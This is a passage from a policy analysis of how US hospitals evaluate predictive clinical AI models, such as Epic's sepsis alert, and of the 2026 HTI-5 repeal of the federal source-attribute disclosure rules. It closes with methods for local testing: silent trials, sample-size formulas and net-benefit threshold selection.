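*Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a protocol for an experiment that addresses the question more directly. Physicians read hypothetical cases in a web survey, and the researchers vary the clinical risk, the AI's result and the amount of information about the AI, then measure whether physicians accept and use the tool. A rise in acceptance would not by itself show that the information helped, because more detail might persuade physicians to accept good and bad models alike. Useful information should make them more willing to accept a good model and less willing to accept a bad one.

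Researchers have also begun to test reliance on conversational AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians held spoken consultations with a simulated patient about a difficult case, either with an AI assistant or without diagnostic aids. The researchers expected the assistant to raise diagnostic accuracy, but expected physicians to submit more wrong diagnoses when it displayed a wrong suggestion. Because the experiment doesn't vary what physicians know about the AI, it can measure overreliance but can't show whether a model card would reduce it.

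None of these designs tests what happens when a clinician reads about a model's limits in advance and then works with it for months. Hospitals would normally introduce a model this way, and it gives clinicians more chance to learn when to distrust it. But they would be busier than people answering a survey, and after many false alarms they might ignore correct alerts too.

### How many hospitals test their models?

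A hospital has more time than a clinician to evaluate a model and can see its results across many patients. It can also check the model against its own records, regardless of what the developer discloses. National surveys provide data on whether hospitals do this.

In 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues published one of the first national analyses in *Health Affairs*. They used 2,425 acute-care hospitals' responses to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the developer of their record software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias on that data.

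About a quarter of all hospitals were using predictive models they had not tested locally for accuracy, and more than a third were using models they had not tested locally for bias. Nong told Tradeoffs (2025) that predictive models had become widespread in hospitals while evaluation for bias had not. A model can pass an accuracy test and still be biased, as was the commercial algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness.

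In the 2024 survey, the newest available, ASTP (as ONC was then called) reports that most hospitals using predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and bias and monitored or evaluated them after launch, but fewer did so for most or all of their models. This looks like an improvement on 2023, when fewer than half had tested for bias, but the comparison is uncertain because a hospital may count as evaluating its models after testing only a few. For example, a hospital that runs 20 models may count after testing three, while still using 17 untested models in patient care.

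Monitoring may also lag behind the newest uses. The fastest-growing uses of predictive AI in 2024 were in billing and scheduling. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports increases of 25 percentage points for billing and 16 for scheduling. A committee that checks sepsis alerts might overlook a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, even though that model can also affect care if the clinic double-books those patients.

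### What a reported evaluation may hide

Hospitals report all this about themselves. In the next round (AHA, 2025), each hospital is to answer as of the day it completes the survey. A "yes" on such a form shows that a hospital believes it has evaluated a model, but not that the evaluation could have found a serious fault.

For example, a hospital that tested Epic's first sepsis model by counting every prediction up to discharge could truthfully have reported that it had tested the model's accuracy locally. It might also have concluded that the model was excellent, although at Michigan the model's predictions before clinicians acted were no better than chance.

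A hospital that reports a local test may not have tested the model on its own patients. Nong and colleagues counted an evaluation as local if it used data from the hospital's health system, so a small hospital could presumably answer "yes" because its system had tested the model on patients at a large teaching hospital. Accuracy can vary within one network, as it did for Epic's model, so the result might not hold for the small hospital.

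The survey also doesn't show whether hospitals monitor the right measures. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC of EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, would have missed its worsening calibration but could still have answered that it monitored the model.

AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) is somewhat more positive. It welcomes the finding that most hospitals evaluate their tools, and says that variation in the depth of evaluation shows the need for clearer governance. Both points are fair. The surveys are useful for finding hospitals that do nothing, because a hospital has little reason to report falsely that it has not tested a model. They are much less useful for distinguishing good oversight from poor oversight among hospitals that report testing.

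### The gap between rich and poor hospitals

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to report evaluating models locally if they developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* contrasts hospitals that built their own tools with those that used an algorithm from their electronic health record developer.

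Some of that contrast is to be expected, because a hospital that trains a model on its own patients will normally test it on them as part of the work, and it already employs people who can. A hospital that buys a finished model has to find the staff and extract the data separately. The contrast is still a problem for oversight, because hospitals that did not build a model know least about it, and so have the most to learn from a local test, but are less likely to run one.

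Poorer hospitals are also less likely to have models at all. In the 2023 data, critical access hospitals (small, mostly remote hospitals that Medicare pays under special terms), other rural hospitals and hospitals serving deprived areas used them less. In the 2024 survey, independent hospitals were still much less likely to have them than hospitals in larger systems. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 90% of hospitals using the leading record developer's software had models, compared with 50% of hospitals using other software.

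These differences partly overlap, since large systems may be more likely to buy from the leading developer, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. We also don't know how much harm the gap does. The AHA warns that a technology gap can become a gap in care for patients of rural and independent hospitals, but that is true only if the models help. For example, a small hospital that never turned on the first version of Epic's sepsis model probably lost little.

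Disclosures arguably matter most for small hospitals that do use models, because such a hospital can read a developer's document even if it has no data scientist to run a test. But somebody still has to interpret the document, and a figure from another hospital may not apply. A small hospital would learn little from an AUROC but could benefit from knowing that a model had never been tested outside large teaching hospitals. Nong and colleagues recommend technical support, evaluation tools and education for hospitals. These would probably help a hospital without analysts more than a longer list of attributes would.

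### What committees do with disclosures

A hospital committee could use a disclosure to reject a model, choose a different one, change a threshold or call for a local test. When ONC proposed to remove the attributes, it said it had no public evidence that the requirements had led hospitals to act, for example by dropping a model that was faulty or that nobody had tested, or by checking a model already in use against their own patients' records. It had also found no published research showing that the attributes had improved how organisations evaluate AI, and concluded that it had been wrong to assume they would be valuable to hospitals choosing a tool.

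Hospitals disagreed. In its comments on the proposal, the American Hospital Association (AHA 2026), which has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other organisations, asked ONC to keep the requirement. Hospitals had told it that this was one of the few transparency standards that gave them information to help them buy and implement AI tools. WEDI (2026), an industry group that works on health data exchange, heard at a members' session on 3 February 2026 that physicians found the requirement valuable when buying, implementing and using AI.

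The buyers and users of a model can overlap. In a small practice, the doctor who sees the alerts may also have chosen the software. That doctor may read the model's description once, before buying, and never look at it again while treating patients.

These letters are better evidence than ONC's argument might suggest, because they describe the people most likely to read the attributes. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal, and that some told ONC the real readers were governance, procurement and safety teams. But the letters are weak evidence of use. AHA and WEDI report what others told them, and neither gives a count or names a hospital that rejected a model because of an attribute. Hospitals also have a reason to defend the requirement, since it gives them information and developers pay for compliance.

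There are some signs that governance teams built the attributes into their procedures. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on AI governance, refers to an intake checklist that requires the source attributes for any clinical AI tool. It also claims that HTI-1 led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards, but doesn't name them in that passage. The handbook states that a hospital must be able to provide all 31 attributes for models it has built. This overstates the rule, which placed duties only on developers. If hospitals believed the handbook's claim, HTI-1 may have influenced more of them than its text required.

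A checklist shows that a committee asked for a document, but not whether the document affected its decision. Finding that out would require comparing the committee's decisions, including the models it rejected, with what it would have decided without the document. Hospitals have little reason to publish which models they rejected.

In the clearest recorded case of a committee stopping a model, Michigan's AI committee switched off Epic's sepsis model early in the pandemic because of what was happening in its own wards. Disclosure played no part in the decision, which came more than four years before the source attributes became available.

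Another piece of evidence weakly suggests that hospitals are not using the attributes to choose models. ONC had expected HTI-1 to help hospitals choose more sensitive sepsis models, and had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years. Yet about eight months after the attributes became available, more than 100 organisations were still running the older, less accurate version of Epic's sepsis model. Eight months is a short time in hospital procurement, and replacing a model takes staff time. Still, if hospitals had been using the attributes to choose better sepsis models, one would have expected to see it first in a move away from this older version.

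Disclosure can also work even if no one at the hospital reads it. A developer that must report a model's external validation may decide to run one, or may withdraw a model it would be embarrassed to describe. Epic improved its model briefs after Lu and colleagues criticised them. Counting how often users open the information, or surveying hospitals, would not detect this kind of effect. But the effect depends on the developer expecting someone to look, and HTI-1 kept the attributes inside customers' software, where outside researchers could not easily read them.

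### Can a hospital refuse its developer's model?

Information is of little use to a hospital that can't act on it. Most hospitals with predictive models get at least some of them from the company that supplies their record software, and a hospital is unlikely to replace its record system over one unsatisfactory sepsis score. If the company also runs the model on its own computers, the hospital may be unable to inspect or change it. These limits may mean that disclosure to hospitals is pointless and that only a regulator or the developer can fix a bad model.

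This is partly right. A hospital could not have fixed how poorly Epic's first sepsis model ranked patients by risk. A small hospital also has little bargaining power with a company that supplies half of the country's acute care hospitals, and can't make it run a subgroup analysis.

Refusing a model is easier than altering it. The certification criterion for decision support requires software to let users activate the predictive tools they want, and ONC's proposal would keep that ability but narrow the types of data it covers. Michigan stopped Epic's sepsis alerts without giving up its record system. Hospitals can also get models from other sources, as about half of those with predictive models have done.

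For this kind of model, a hospital usually has a decision to make, and information can improve that decision. The obstacles are more likely to be money and staff, because an outside model needs a contract, a connection to the record system and someone to maintain it. A hospital that can't afford these may have to choose between its record developer's model and no model. It may also feel pressure to keep a sepsis alert running because switching one off looks careless.

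Even then, a hospital that learns the alert rarely changes anyone's treatment can turn it off and save nurses time. It couldn't do this if the developer had built the model's outputs too deeply into the software to be switched off. The sepsis evidence doesn't show how common such models are. Staff using one could still learn from a disclosure when to distrust its output, although the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives little reason to expect clinicians to catch the errors by themselves.

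## Why was the requirement repealed, and which duties remain?

ONC said it repealed the disclosure duties because it saw little sign that clinicians used the attributes, thought compliance cost developers too much, and regarded the safety and fairness of algorithms as matters for other regulators. From 28 December 2026, most of the remaining duties fall on hospitals. Many predictive tools in record software also do not undergo review by FDA, which regulates medical devices. For those tools, no federal rule will require the developer to tell a hospital how it built or tested the model.

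### From proposal to final rule

ONC's parent department, HHS (2025), announced the proposal on 22 December 2025, citing President Trump's order on deregulation and his aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register a week later. ONC withdrew the unfinished parts of HTI-2, an earlier proposed rule, that same day, according to McDermott's *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives 27 February 2026 as the deadline for comments.

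The source attributes were a small part of the proposal. ONC wanted to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven others, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described as changing nearly 70% of the existing requirements.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and postponed decisions on its information-blocking rules, which prohibit withholding health data. ONC had planned to remove 34 criteria, so it dropped 20 of those removals after the comment period, but it still removed the attributes.

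### What HTI-5 removes and what it leaves

The certification criterion for decision support remains in a shorter form. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the deleted paragraphs, which contained all the provisions specific to the disclosures.

| Duty on developers of certified software | After HTI-5 |
|---|---|
| Show users the source attributes | Removed |
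| Let users edit the attributes and add their own | Removed |
| Analyse and reduce the risks of each predictive model they supply | Removed |
| Keep the attributes and risk practices up to date | Removed |
| Let chosen users activate rule-based and predictive tools | Stays |
| Let the hospital configure tools by user role | Stays |
| Collect users' feedback on rule-based tools | Appears to stay |

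A hospital will still be able to turn a certified sepsis alert on or off, but the developer will no longer have to explain what the alert is based on. The last row is less certain than the others because it is based on Pennic's list leaving out the feedback paragraph.

ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* scheduled the change to this criterion for the final rule's effective date. According to Nonalgorithmic, both the attributes and the risk management duty end on that date, 28 December 2026. Other parts of HTI-5 start later. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter, counts 13 changes on the effective date, seven on 1 January 2027 and one on 1 January 2030.

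Developers can keep showing the attributes, and some probably will because they have already built the screens. But they can also leave old entries uncorrected, and an outdated accuracy figure may mislead a hospital more than a blank. A hospital that relies on the entries would benefit from saving a dated copy before a software update changes or removes them.

### ONC's case for repeal

ONC argued in the proposal that it had no public evidence that anyone used the attributes, or that hospitals had dropped or tested a model because of them. It concluded that transparency about how developers design and test AI "may not have the savings and benefits we anticipated", as quoted by Healthcare Dive. In the final rule, according to Gayed, ONC added that the requirements affected a relatively limited group of developers.

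That last point is true but does little for ONC's case, because those few developers supply nearly every hospital in the country.

ONC estimates the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion. According to Pennic, this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, starting in 2027, at a 7% discount rate. Dividing the yearly saving by the discount rate gives roughly the same figure, about $1.54 billion. The estimate covers all 21 changes to the criteria as well as lighter testing rules, so removing the attributes can account for only part of it.

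Even if they accounted for all $108.1 million a year, the cost would be fairly small for each hospital, at about $22,000 a year for each of the nearly 5,000 members of the American Hospital Association (AHA). A hospital that had to investigate a model itself because it lacked the developer's information would probably spend more than that on staff time for that model alone. Many hospitals would also be investigating the same model, which its developer has to describe only once.

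ONC had earlier estimated the benefits at up to $3 billion over ten years, much more than these costs. It no longer trusts that estimate, but it had no measurement to replace it. The cost estimate is also a forecast, although the cost of building a screen is easier to forecast than the value of a better purchasing decision.

Nonalgorithmic reports that the requirement was also repealed because the compliance burden discouraged investment. In the final rule, ONC predicts that cheaper certification will bring in more developers and give hospitals and doctors more choice. This could well happen, particularly among small companies that can't spread the cost of certification over hundreds of customers. But the more products hospitals can choose from, the more they need comparable information about them, which a common list of attributes was meant to provide.

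### Objections to the repeal

Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, including the AHA and the data exchange group WEDI. ONC also received comments from outside hospitals and their suppliers, including from the American Medical Informatics Association, the American College of Physicians, California's attorney general and Minnesota's health department.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, was happier with the final rule because ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. The association did not mention the attributes in its statement on the rule, though it had complained about them in 2025.

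The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) took a middle position. It criticized the format that HTI-1 prescribed but wanted developers to keep disclosing a short, standard set of clinically useful facts. This is probably the most sensible proposal in the debate. ONC's evidence was mostly about a long list inside busy clinicians' software, and one can accept that evidence without concluding that developers should have to disclose nothing.

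What would belong on a short list depends on the tool. For a sepsis alert, the evidence on Epic's model suggests something like this:

- the version of the model and the date of its last test
- what the developer counted as sepsis, and when it considered the sepsis to have begun
- sensitivity and positive predictive value at the recommended threshold, with the share of test patients who had sepsis
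- whether the test counted predictions made after clinicians had begun to act
- which inputs reflect clinicians' own decisions, such as antibiotic orders

This list is illustrative and is not RSNA's. HTI-1 did not specifically require any of its five items for a predictive model. A hospital with a truthful answer to the fourth item for Epic's first sepsis model would at least have known what to ask next.

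The problem with a short list is that somebody has to choose the items for each kind of tool. ONC avoided this by leaving the choice of measures to developers and professional bodies. A specialist society like RSNA could choose the items for imaging software, but it is less clear who would choose them for a model that predicts missed appointments.

### Does it matter that clinicians rarely read the attributes?

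Low readership counts against HTI-1 because ONC wanted clinicians to use the attributes in care. If almost none did, that part of the policy failed, and requiring developers to maintain the display is wasteful.

The information may still have been useful to hospitals, since a committee may need to read a model's description only once before adopting it. *Nonalgorithmic* describes a second use for the attributes, as a record of the developer's promises that a hospital could later compare with the model's behaviour. One person might consult that record once a year, when a model starts raising too many alerts.

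The case for the attributes also has a weakness, because its defenders could not name a hospital that had rejected or reconfigured a model because of an attribute. ONC was entitled to ask for such an example, but it issued its proposal less than a year after the duties began, which is hardly enough time for hospitals to buy a model, find a problem and publish an account of it. ONC could have asked developers for usage logs, surveyed hospital committees, or dropped the display for clinicians while keeping a document for buyers. The evidence on readership supports the last option better than it supports full repeal.

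A stronger argument for changing the rule was that the attributes often left out what a hospital most needed to know. That is a reason to improve the list, but ONC did not replace it.

ONC's decision to keep its privacy and security criteria makes the repeal harder to defend. It had also proposed removing all 13 of those criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that providers feared having to verify these features themselves, and that small and rural providers worried they lacked the bargaining power to get them written into contracts. Those small and rural providers have no more bargaining power when they ask for information about a model.

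Gayed defends the distinction, arguing that the government should guarantee security features that buyers can't easily check, while the way a company explains its AI is a design choice that can be left to the market. This is partly right, because a hospital with analysts can measure a model's accuracy on its own patients. But it can't learn from testing which patients the training data came from or how the developer labelled them, and many small hospitals have no analysts.

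### What binds whom after the repeal

Several other rules and documents apply to predictive models in US hospitals, but they were written for different purposes and none replaces the attributes.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What a hospital gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal nondiscrimination rule | Hospitals and others that receive federal health funds | A duty to look for discriminatory tools, but no information |
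| FDA device rules | Developers whose software counts as a device | Evidence that FDA has reviewed |
| State AI laws | Mostly hospitals, clinicians and insurers | Little about how well a model works |
| Purchase contract | The hospital and the developer | Whatever the hospital can negotiate |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI documents | Nobody | Guidance and a template |
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers in the EU | Instructions that include accuracy, but not yet |

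### The nondiscrimination rule

One of the two regimes ONC pointed to is a 2024 rule against discrimination in health care, issued under the Affordable Care Act. Its section on decision support tools, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits hospitals that receive federal funds from discriminating through these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It covers paper checklists as well as software. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

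To meet this duty, a hospital has to know what goes into its models. HTI-1 made developers of certified software disclose several of the relevant inputs. After the repeal, the hospital still has the duty but no longer has a guaranteed source for that information. When HHS issued the nondiscrimination rule, it said it might consider a hospital's size and resources, and whether the developer had given it information about possible discrimination, when judging whether the hospital's efforts were reasonable. A small hospital that received no such information may therefore have a better excuse, but its patients are no better protected from discrimination.

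A hospital also could not identify every discriminatory tool from a list of inputs. The commercial algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness did not use race as an input. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but a hospital that searched its inventory only for models using race would have missed it.

The nondiscrimination rule also doesn't require accuracy as such. A sepsis model that is no better than chance for any group of patients may comply with it. Nonalgorithmic concludes that this rule is now the only federal minimum for tools outside FDA's review. If so, that minimum would not have addressed any of the three faults in Epic's first model.

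### FDA's device rules

FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, but Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
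4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition gives developers some reason to disclose. In its guidance on the exemption, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used to develop it and how they validated it. A company that wants to stay outside device regulation can use this description to support its claim to the exemption. But the guidance isn't binding, and it covers what a clinician needs to judge a recommendation, which differs somewhat from what a committee needs to choose a threshold.

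A sepsis alert fits the exemption badly. FDA's 2022 guidance treats software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, because a clinician has little time to review the reasons. By then, Epic's first model had already spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. FDA has since authorised at least one sepsis tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. A hospital considering a tool like that can read FDA's public summary of the evidence, whereas nobody had to check the figures in source attributes.

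In January 2026 FDA revised its guidance and gave developers more freedom. For example, it said it would generally not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. HHS loosened both regimes within a year, while ONC was citing FDA as the proper regulator of algorithms. ONC is right that FDA has more expertise in judging whether a medical algorithm is safe, but FDA doesn't examine many of the models in question, including those for billing, scheduling and readmission.

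### State laws

State laws on AI in health care mostly protect patients directly. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to tell patients when AI is used in their treatment. Neither law requires anyone to tell hospitals how often a sepsis alert is wrong.

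Colorado's 2024 AI law was to require developers of high-risk systems to document their data, limits and evaluations for the organisations that deploy them, but legislators postponed it in 2025, before it took effect. Hospitals can't plan purchases around this duty until it is in force, and a health system that operates in several states may face different rules in each.

### Contracts

The purchase contract is the most direct substitute for the repealed requirement. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their agreements and to ask for them again with every model update. A hospital could improve on the old list by also asking how the developer defined the outcome and which predictions it counted. It could also require notice before the developer changes a model, and the right to run a new version silently before using it in care.

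Hospitals that signed contracts while HTI-1 was in force had little reason to ask for information the law already required, so many of those contracts probably don't mention it. These hospitals may have to wait for renewal or ask for an amendment.

A contract also can't easily replace the developer's duty to pass on one customer's test results to the others. A hospital can ask the developer to promise this in its contract, but another hospital's agreement may require the developer to keep that hospital's results confidential. Hospitals would need to agree on a common clause that allows developers to share test results. Large hospital systems would have to lead, since they run most of the tests and have the most influence over developers.

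A powerful buyer like Medicare can demand compliance from AI companies, but a rural hospital with one IT manager can't expect the same response from its developer. In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, six companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments in six states. In the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six over late decisions, apparently wrong denials and an unfinished website for providers, according to Nonalgorithmic's description of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. CMS could see this because it had records of both decisions.

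### Voluntary guidance and model cards

Hospitals can also turn to voluntary standards. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, quality monitoring, risk and bias assessment, and confidential reporting of safety events. The two organisations said more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

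The coalition has also published a model card for developers to fill in, which it designed with HTI-1's requirements in mind. A hospital can attach the card to a contract, and a developer can complete it once for all its customers. The card could preserve much of what was useful in the attributes, and the coalition can revise it faster than ONC could revise a regulation.

But a developer can refuse to fill in the card, or omit an unfavourable result, without breaking any rule. Hospitals also do not have to follow the guidance to be accredited. If the Joint Commission required it, hospitals would have to ask developers for the information, and developers would get the same request from thousands of customers. That would put the legal burden on hospitals, including those least able to bear it, but it might still work better than leaving each hospital to negotiate alone.

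Hospitals seem to want more help with AI than the repeal leaves them. In June 2026, four months before the repeal, HHS officials reported that responses to a broad request for information about AI in health care showed the sector wanted support with governance and help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). The repeal removes one source of that help, which might matter less if HHS offered something more practical, such as shared test results or technical staff for small hospitals.

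### The European comparison

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both developers and deployers. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and how the developer measured it, known circumstances that could affect performance, and the human oversight the system needs. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular groups of people and the data used for training and testing.

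Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend the system's use. The hospital must also make sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

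HTI-1 had no counterpart to Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which requires deployers to monitor a model against its instructions and so gives them a reason to read those instructions. The European rules could still produce paperwork that nobody uses well. Article 13 leaves providers a good deal of room in choosing an accuracy measure, and an AUROC that counts every prediction up to discharge might satisfy it.

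The duties have not yet begun for medical AI, so nobody can say how well this works. Sepsis software would usually fall under the Act as a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to move the start date for such products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, which include the triage of emergency patients, they moved it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission has also proposed a change to the Act under which Articles 13 and 26 would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

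The Act does not protect US hospitals, but it may still help them. If its duties take effect as planned, a company that sells the same model in the US and Europe will have to write the instructions it requires for Europe. A US hospital could then ask for a copy, and the developer could hardly cite the cost of writing them as a reason to refuse.

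## What must a hospital find out for itself?

A hospital has to measure for itself whatever depends on its patients and staff. The order of the work matters because an early mistake, such as counting the wrong predictions, distorts every later figure.

### Fix the outcome and the moment of prediction

Before looking at results, the hospital should write down which patients the alert covers, what counts as sepsis, how soon sepsis must follow for an alert to be correct, and what staff will do when one appears. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends specifying the use first, then examining how the inputs and the outcome arise, and only then measuring performance under conditions that match the use. This step could have exposed the late timing of Epic's first sepsis model.

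A workable definition might cover adults in the emergency department and on the wards, and count an alert as correct if the patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria within eight hours. It might include only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Other choices are defensible, but a hospital that makes them after seeing the results will be tempted to pick those that make the model look better. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUROC of either 0.86 or 0.62 for the same model and patients, depending on how they counted.

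The hospital needs the developer to say which outcome and onset time it trained the model on, which inputs the model uses, and when each input becomes available to the model, because the hospital can't work these out from the model's scores. Only the hospital knows when its clinicians usually act and how they record the condition. UW Health in Wisconsin has clinicians review each model against outcome labels that suit its intended use, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*.

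### Run the model silently

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live data with the scores hidden from clinicians, then compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Unlike a test on old records, a silent trial also shows whether the data reach the model on time and in the right form.

A hospital's own findings can matter more than anything about the model itself. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset, but 0.50 in a silent trial of 523 kidneys in late 2020, when it flagged every kidney.

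The main problem was the file format. The training images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. The team had first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but adding age and side to the model barely helped.

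The team had used the silent trial to repair the model, so it needed new patients to test whether the repair worked. It retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was about 0.91. That trial included only 75 obstructed kidneys, from 28 patients, so the figure is less certain than it looks. A developer can specify the file format a model expects, but it can't see when a hospital sends a different one.

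Other hospitals have run similar trials. Tufts Medicine ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently for eleven weeks. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model that predicts length of stay for six months, covering 1,052 admissions, and summarised the results each month (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). Each summary covered about 175 admissions on average, which is probably enough to notice a collapse in accuracy but not a gradual decline.

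*Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap and argues for silent trials to fill it. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found that methods for silent trials varied and cited another review that found no formal guidance.

A silent trial can't show how nurses will respond to an alert. It is also hard to run when the new model would replace an alert that staff already rely on. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied depended on Epic's sepsis model for care, so they could not hide both the first and second versions from clinicians. They switched the live alerts to the second version and kept the first running in the background.

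### How many patients does a test need?

Small tests can make a model look better or worse than it is. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed rate ranged from 0 to about 30% across tests, so a hospital with an unlucky sample would have rejected a good model.

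Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for the size of a test. For sensitivity:

admissions needed = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (standard error² × prevalence)

For 95% confidence, the standard error is the margin of error that the hospital will accept divided by 1.96. For a sensitivity near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the hospital needs 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ (0.10 ÷ 1.96)², or about 93 patients with sepsis. Dividing that number by the prevalence of sepsis gives the number of admissions needed. The table adds other goals. Its row on correct alerts uses the hypothetical model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

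| Goal | Admissions at 7% prevalence | Admissions at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity within 10 points (93 cases) | 1,330 | 4,650 |
| Sensitivity within 5 points (369 cases) | 5,270 | 18,450 |
| Sensitivity within 10 points, for one patient in ten | 13,300 | 46,500 |
| Share of alerts that are correct, within 5 points | 2,420 | 1,630 |
| Ratio of observed to expected cases, within about 20% | 1,330 | 4,900 |
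| A calibration curve, by the rule of thumb of 200 cases | 2,860 | 10,000 |

Whittle and colleagues suggest a margin of 5 points or less, so 93 cases is a bare minimum. Riley and colleagues consider the 200-case rule only a starting point, because a test's precision also depends on how the predicted risks are spread.

The hospital with little sepsis needs far more admissions to estimate sensitivity than to estimate the share of alerts that are correct, because sensitivity depends only on the few patients who have sepsis, while every alert counts toward the share that are correct. A small hospital may therefore learn fairly soon how often its alerts are wrong, but take much longer to learn how many cases they miss.

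The hardest thing for a hospital to measure is how well a model works in subgroups of patients. The Tufts trial covered almost 32,000 hospitalisations but only 77 sepsis cases among Black patients. The model caught 60% of those cases, give or take about 11 points, against 63% among White patients, so there could still be a sizeable gap in either direction. Large differences are easier to detect. The model caught 35% of cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance even though the younger group had only 54 cases.

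### Choose a threshold

To choose a threshold, a hospital has to decide how many false alerts it would accept for each true one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* argues that this is a medical judgement. A common statistical shortcut picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but this treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

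The judgement can be expressed as a risk, t, at which a clinician would just be willing to act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. A measure called net benefit uses those odds to weigh false alerts against true ones:

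net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts and n the number of patients. At t = 10%, a false alert counts one ninth as much as a true one. The hypothetical model produced 560 true and 930 false alerts per 10,000 admissions at 7% prevalence, and 160 true and 980 false at 2%:

- At 7% prevalence: 0.056 − 0.093 ÷ 9 = about 0.046
- At 2% prevalence: 0.016 − 0.098 ÷ 9 = about 0.005

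The first hospital gains as much from the alert as it would from finding 46 cases per 1,000 admissions with no false alerts, and the second gains as much as it would from finding 5. The net benefit is zero without an alert, and it is negative at both hospitals if staff respond to every patient as if flagged.

Rearranging the formula shows that an alert is better than no alert only if its positive predictive value is above t. At the second hospital, the alert's positive predictive value is about 14%, so it would do more harm than good if clinicians there would act only at a risk of 15% or more.

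The threshold t depends on the action the alert triggers, and clinicians can disagree about it. For an ovarian cancer model, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so it makes sense to calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds.

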